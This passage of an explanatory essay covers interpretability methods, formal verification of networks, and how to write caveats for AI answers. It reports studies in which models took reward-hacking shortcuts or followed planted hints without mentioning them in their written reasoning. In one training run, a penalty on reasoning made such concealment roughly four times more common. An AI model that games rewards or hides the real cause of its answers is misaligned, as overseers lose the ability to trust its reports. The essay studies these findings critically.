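The same study helps explain why chatbots sometimes invent facts about people. Features that lead the model to decline a question were active by default. When a name was familiar from training, other features suppressed them and the model answered. If the name is familiar but the particular fact is not, the model may guess. Users therefore have reason to be especially careful with obscure details about well-known people.

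The researchers checked such findings by changing features and watching the output. They reported that tracing gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which describes activations in ordinary English. It uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The two copies are trained together, and a text earns a higher reward the more accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation from it.

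This helped the team find a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began to answer. The team then searched the training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

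But the texts also contain a lot of made-up content. The text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers can catch such errors by checking the passage, but they have no similar way to check a statement about the model's reasons. They advise paying more attention to general themes and recurring claims than to specific details.

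The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This figure covers only a single layer, and the missing part could matter a great deal to a particular answer, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior the method explains. When the researchers edited a text to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's poem changed as intended only about half the time.

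*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that researchers are still far from completely understanding neural networks. By ARC's demanding standard, people understand a network roughly when they can explain its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. One of ARC's networks has 10 weights and picks out the smaller of two numbers. ARC calculated from the weights that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by testing would have taken tens of thousands of cases.

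The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, while language models have billions. ARC's researchers have so far failed to understand a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

### Can people believe the written reasoning?

Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer is much easier than studying its activations, but that reasoning may not describe what led to the answer.

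Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint, and picked out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently made a difference in those cases, but it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

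Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar in a newer model. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of scoring well without really doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

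| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). The penalty on the reasoning is the likely cause, because in a comparable run without it, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

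A problem revealed in the written reasoning is therefore worth taking seriously, but finding none there is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A person reading the reasoning could have learned of nearly nine in ten shortcuts at the start of Google's run, but fewer than two in three by the end. Developers who want to keep this source of evidence should avoid penalizing reasoning that reveals problems.

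How much we need to look inside a model depends on the kind of answer it gives. People can check a written proof without knowing how the model found it. But if a chatbot recommends a pension fund and lists good reasons, the user would want to know whether the real cause was an advertisement on a web page the chatbot had just read.

### Proving what a network will do

Explanations of a network can be wrong, but people can prove some facts about its outputs. The simplest method is to replace each number with a range and follow the ranges through the network. Suppose a network computes ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(0.5 − x), and x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1.

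1. 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. These numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
2. 0.5 − x lies between −0.6 and −0.4. These are negative, so ReLU turns them into 0.
3. The output therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

This covers infinitely many values of x, which no amount of testing could do.

The bounds can also be much too wide. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. But if x is between 0.9 and 1.1, so is each ReLU(x), and the method bounds the output between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 because it ignores that both terms contain the same x. These bounds are still true, so the method is sound, but it isn't complete, because it can't confirm some true claims, such as "the output never exceeds 0.1".

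Splitting the range into 20 equal pieces shrinks the bounds to −0.01 and 0.01. Splitting soon becomes impractical with more inputs, because dividing each of 100 inputs' ranges in two produces 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Better verifiers track how the numbers depend on one another and split ranges only where it helps.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs. Among other properties, they proved for most of the networks that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within certain distances, the network won't report that there is no conflict.

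People can write that property down because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. With scans, they usually have to settle for *local robustness*, which means the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Proving this would rule out some of the absurd failures that slight changes to an image can cause, but it wouldn't show that the original answer was right. Nobody can prove that a network never misses a tumor, because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show one.

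The asthma problem is easier to specify. The property would be that changing "asthma" alone from no to yes never lowers a patient's predicted risk. For a small network with 46 inputs, a modern verifier might well find a patient for whom this fails. But somebody would first have to think of checking asthma, and in the 1990s the team noticed it through the readable rule.

Whole language models still cannot be verified. Ladner and Althoff wanted to guarantee that sparse features stay close to the computation they are meant to explain, but they could verify only one layer at a time, starting from activations observed at that layer rather than from every possible rewording of the sentence. For an early layer of GPT-2, the guaranteed error was typically below 1 for every activation, but rewording a sentence can change activations by about that much. The errors were larger in later layers. Retraining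 the features for one layer cut the guaranteed error by about 90%, but even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer similar guarantees for *attention*, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the others. For example, they can certify that the words that receive the most attention stay the same throughout a small range of inputs.

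### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

People would often rather have a guarantee about a network's overall accuracy than about its behavior near one input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) show how understanding a network can help prove such a guarantee in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and is a very simple version of the kind used in language models.

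There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or almost 17 million, so a computer can try them all. That proves the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, but it takes a lot of computation and would be infeasible for a larger network.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the networks do the task. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49 if both are in the list. The network then copies the number that gets the most attention.

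This makes a shorter proof possible. The network's output depends on a weighted average over the numbers in the list, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Other proofs save more work by treating many small numbers as a group and assuming the worst case for the whole group.

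| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs needed a fuller explanation of the network. When the explanation fitted a network more closely, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A vague or mistaken explanation will give a weak guarantee or need a long proof.

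So far, proof is a much weaker way to measure accuracy than random testing. A few thousand random tests would show with high confidence that such a network is right more than 99% of the time, while the proof guarantees only 70.2%. The proof's advantage is that its guarantee is certain rather than highly probable.

The main obstacle to proofs for larger networks is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose an explanation misses the true activations by 0.01 at each layer, and each layer can at worst double the error it receives. The largest possible error is then 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After ten it is 10.23, over a thousand times the error after one layer. In practice the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless somebody can explain why it doesn't happen.

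Gross and colleagues also had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically, in principle, from sparse features that span all the layers of a model. The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, about 4,000 times the size of the earlier networks. They got a meaningful bound for a single layer, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything.

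Other researchers look for good estimates instead of certainty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of networks with random weights from their structure, using less computation than testing would take. Doing the same for trained networks is an open problem, and may require information about how training changed the weights.

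Looking inside the model would help most with very rare failures. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion cases takes about three billion tests without an error. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at ARC, reports that methods using a model's internal structure can estimate the chance of rare outputs better than simple random testing. Users still couldn't treat these estimates as guarantees.

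### What people can say after looking inside

With a readable model, people can list what it uses, which terms they removed and where it had no data. For instance, a hospital could say that it deleted the asthma term and that nobody should enter heart rates between 40 and 120. If a network is small enough to verify, people can state an exact property and the exact range of inputs for which it holds.

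Inspecting a large opaque model is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If researchers find that a network compares decimals as though they were dates, and suppressing the activations for dates fixes the answer, users have good reason to avoid using the network for decimals. Finding nothing after a day's search may only mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Nobody can yet inspect a large language model and conclude that it has no other harmful pattern, or that it will be wrong less than once in a million answers.

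People can at least test inspection methods the way they test checkers, by planting faults for them to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the model's activations as English text found the underlying cause of the misbehavior more often than agents with other tools, even without access to the training data. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one planted fault in one model.

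## Writing the caveat

The people who check an answer are often not the ones who act on it, so the checkers need to write down what they found. A *caveat* is a statement of the conditions under which an answer holds and how likely it is to be wrong.

Laboratories have long written caveats for measurements. The certificate for a steel block that engineers use to check their tools might give its length as 100.002 mm, plus or minus 0.004 mm, with about 95% confidence, at 20°C. It includes the temperature because steel expands as it warms. At 25°C the block is nearly 0.006 mm longer, which puts it outside the stated range. An engineer can use the block properly without knowing how the laboratory measured it. Similarly, the leaflet in a box of medicine names the illness and the dose, lists people who shouldn't take the drug, and may include a warning that nobody has tested it in pregnancy.

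A caveat for an AI system's answer needs six parts:

1. the exact claim
2. what people checked, and which checker they used
3. the class of cases that the check covers
4. a bound on the error rate, with its confidence level
5. the conditions that would void the caveat
6. what nobody has checked

The usual warning, "AI can make mistakes", has none of them.

### A theorem

A caveat for the Riemann hypothesis might read:

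> Every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The exact statement is in Mathlib. In November 2026 Lean's official kernel and three others accepted a proof of it that uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof covers every zero, not a sample. We have no error rate to give. The result could be wrong only if Lean's logic contains a contradiction, a definition in Mathlib is wrong, or all four kernels wrongly accepted the proof. If anyone reports such a fault, the check should be repeated. The check does not cover any written account of the proof.

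The caveat points to Mathlib because an English summary can differ from the formal statement. It names the kernels and axioms so that someone else can repeat the check, and because Buzzard tells people to ask about them for any formal proof. It gives no percentage because nobody has a record of how often four kernels all accept a false proof. The chance isn't zero, since an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two kernels in July. The last sentence is for mathematicians who want to borrow a step from a written version.

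The caveat "AI can make mistakes" would be true here but misleading. Claude may have made thousands of mistakes on the way to the proof, but the kernels' check doesn't depend on Claude being right.

### A diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses a system that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and it has just reported that a patient's X-ray is clear.

> Version 4 of the system found no pneumonia on this X-ray. We tested this version on 300 X-rays, picked at random from those taken of adults at this hospital between January and June 2026. We judged its answers against the readings of two radiologists who had not seen them. It missed 2 of the 30 cases of pneumonia and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 1% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 2.9%). Only 12 of the patients had a metal implant, and the system was wrong about one of them, so a radiologist should read any X-ray that shows an implant.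 These figures should not be used after a software update, with a new X-ray machine or during an outbreak. We did not test the system on children or for other diseases.

The caveat gives the two kinds of error separately because an overall error rate of 1% sounds better than missing 2 of 30 pneumonia cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Still, only 2 of the system's 271 clear reports (0.7%) were wrong. But if an outbreak tripled the share of patients with pneumonia and the system worked as before, about 2.8% of its clear reports would be wrong.

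The system made one error in 12 cases involving patients with implants, which is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. That range is too wide to help a busy nurse, so the caveat is an instruction to send these patients' X-rays to a radiologist. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not tell the nurse which X-rays to send.

Even a good caveat can't show which of the clear reports are wrong. Discarding doubtful answers can also remove many right ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a language model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard over half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

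### A forecast

Now suppose city officials ask several AI models what would happen if drivers had to pay to enter the center.

> Five AI models forecast, on average, that if the city charges drivers $10 to enter the center from January 2028, 15% fewer cars will enter on weekday mornings in March 2029 than in March 2027. Their forecasts ranged from 12% to 18%. This range is not a margin of error, because the models may all have learned from the same few studies. Nobody has measured how accurate these models are on such questions, so we can't say how likely the forecast is to be wrong. It applies only to this city and assumes that the charge, the exemptions and the bus timetable stay as planned. We did not check the effect on shops or on traffic in nearby streets. We recommend that the city run a six-month trial and count the cars before making the charge permanent.

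The claim names a place, a time of day and two dates so that people can later check whether it was right. A forecast that traffic will "fall significantly" would be almost impossible to prove wrong. The caveat also gives the number of models that agreed, but readers should give this little weight. If the models' mistakes were as closely correlated as those of the nine judges in Kohli's study, the five models would provide about as much evidence as two independent models.

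A city could print "AI can make mistakes" under both this forecast and the Riemann hypothesis, although the forecast has almost no support and the hypothesis is about as certain as anything in mathematics.

### How much checking to pay for

Checking costs money, so how much checking is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost $50,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. A check that catches 80% of errors would save $800 on average, so it is worth paying $300 for.

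A second check of the same quality would not be worth another $300. The first check lowers the chance of an error to 0.4% and the expected loss to $200, so the second could save only $160, even if it were independent of the first. But if a mistake cost $500,000, the second check would save $1,600 and be worth buying.

Checks can also reject right answers. If this check rejects 5% of them, and each false alarm costs $1,000 to sort out, false alarms add about $49 to the check's real price.

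Ignoring false alarms, a check is worth buying when

chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > price of the check

In the example, the break-even chance of an error is 300 / (0.8 × 50,000) = 0.75%.

The 2% chance of an error is an estimate. If it comes from 6 errors in 300 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The check would then save between just under $300 and about $1,700 on average, so it is worth buying almost anywhere in that range. The decision is less clear for a system that made no errors in 300 cases, where the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. It would take about 400 cases without an error to bring that bound down to the break-even point of 0.75%. If a mistake cost $5 million, the break-even point would be lower, and reaching it would take about 40,000 cases.

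Sometimes uncertainty about the error rate makes no difference. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is still 2%, so for a single answer the check still saves $800 on average.

Knowing the true error rate matters more if the system will give a thousand answers. At an error rate of 0.5%, the check saves only $200 per answer, so paying $300 for it wastes $100 each time. There is an even chance that this is the true rate, so finding out beforehand is worth up to $50 per answer. That is too little to justify much effort for one answer, but for a thousand it comes to $50,000, which would pay for a lot of testing. The possible losses are also much further apart. Without checks, a thousand answers would lead to losses of about $250,000 at the lower rate and $1.75 million at the higher one. A company that could not survive the larger loss should be more cautious than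 the average loss alone would justify.

The city officials have no error rate to put into the formula, but they can still work out the break-even point. Suppose a failed scheme would waste $20 million, and a six-month trial costs $1 million and would reveal 80% of failures. The trial is worth running if the chance of failure is above 1 / (0.8 × 20), or about 6%. Agreement among five models seems unlikely to justify a lower estimate.

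### What readers do with warnings

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. For "AI can make mistakes", helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". Some respondents wanted information that belongs in a proper caveat, including how often AI is wrong and, as one asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

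A warning may fail even if people like it. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw a different diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT. Adding the standard warning did not help. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey of 52 people, found no significant effect from making a disclaimer more prominent. Some people took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more.

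Telling people to verify an answer may work better when they have a way to do it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people solved logic problems and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from an AI model. A disclaimer urging them to verify the advice made them better at telling when to follow it on the logic problems, but not on the bean estimates. Perhaps this is because people can check a logic problem by rereading the argument, but can't see all the beans to count them.

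Detail alone is not enough either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers warned writers about specific problems, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the writers were no more likely to edit the AI's text. They may have noticed the problems and accepted them.

### What readers do with stated confidence

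*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early, encouraging experiment on expressing doubt. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult medical questions, and most of them also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. When some of the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system 74.8% of the time instead of 80.9%, and their own accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

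The system in that experiment expressed doubt at random, so its doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The doubt probably helped by making people more careful, since they searched more on their own when they saw it. People without AI were right 74.2% of the time, so at best the doubt undid most of the harm from a bad system.

More detailed signals have not done better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar test of three ways of showing uncertainty, with 192 people. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Giving a figure for each step of the reasoning made them check less, and they opened the links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty. A single figure for the whole answer had neither effect. None of the three improved accuracy, perhaps because the model was often confident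 when it was wrong.

Readers also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. In an experiment with 5,151 people, labels made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62.

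A caveat that gives a percentage should specify what it is a percentage of. For example, "Wrong on 3 of 300 X-rays from this hospital" is harder to misread than "99% confidence".

The words of a caveat can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer, but they are imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. A model that uses these phrases inaccurately can badly mislead people. European medicine leaflets reduce the ambiguity by putting figures next to the words. A "common" side effect may affect up to 1 in 10 people, and an "uncommon" one up to 1 in 100.

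### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Adding an explanation of why the answer is right can mislead readers about how much the model knows. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.6, little better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

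Steyvers and colleagues then looked at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its probability was low. People judged these answers more accurately, but did not answer the questions any better themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but didn't know enough to give a better one.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports a trial with junior medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly raise it.

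Sources are more useful than explanations if people can and do check them. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. Yet *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer. It would be sensible to quote the relevant passage next to the claim, so that readers can check it in a few seconds.

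None of these experiments tested a caveat with all six parts, so it is unclear how much one would improve people's decisions. But the results suggest that a caveat should be short and tell readers what to do.

### Who should write each part

People who don't know the subject can write much of a caveat. An assistant can run the kernels on a proof and list its axioms. For a diagnostic system, an assistant can record the version, count the errors and calculate an interval for the error rate. Anyone who knows the costs can work out whether another check is worth doing.

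Writing the specification requires an expert. For example, someone has to decide whether "pneumonia" includes a faint early infection that a doctor would watch but not treat. That decision could change the number of errors even if the system stays the same. For the traffic charge, engineers can define what counts as a car entering the center, but residents and shopkeepers should have a say in which other effects matter.

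Choosing the class of cases also takes knowledge of the subject. A radiographer may notice that a set of 300 chest X-rays contains two groups, one from portable machines and one from the main scanner, where a statistician might treat them all alike. If the system does worse on the portable images, a single error rate for all 300 will be too low for the sickest patients, who are often X-rayed with portable machines.

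The list of voiding conditions is the hardest part to write, because it has to cover changes that haven't happened yet. Asking people with different jobs helps. A technician may know that the hospital is about to replace its X-ray machines, while a doctor may know that a new vaccine will change which patients come in. An AI system can suggest more conditions, and experts can decide which ones matter. The list will probably still be incomplete, so the caveat should have an expiry date, after which somebody has to repeat the check.
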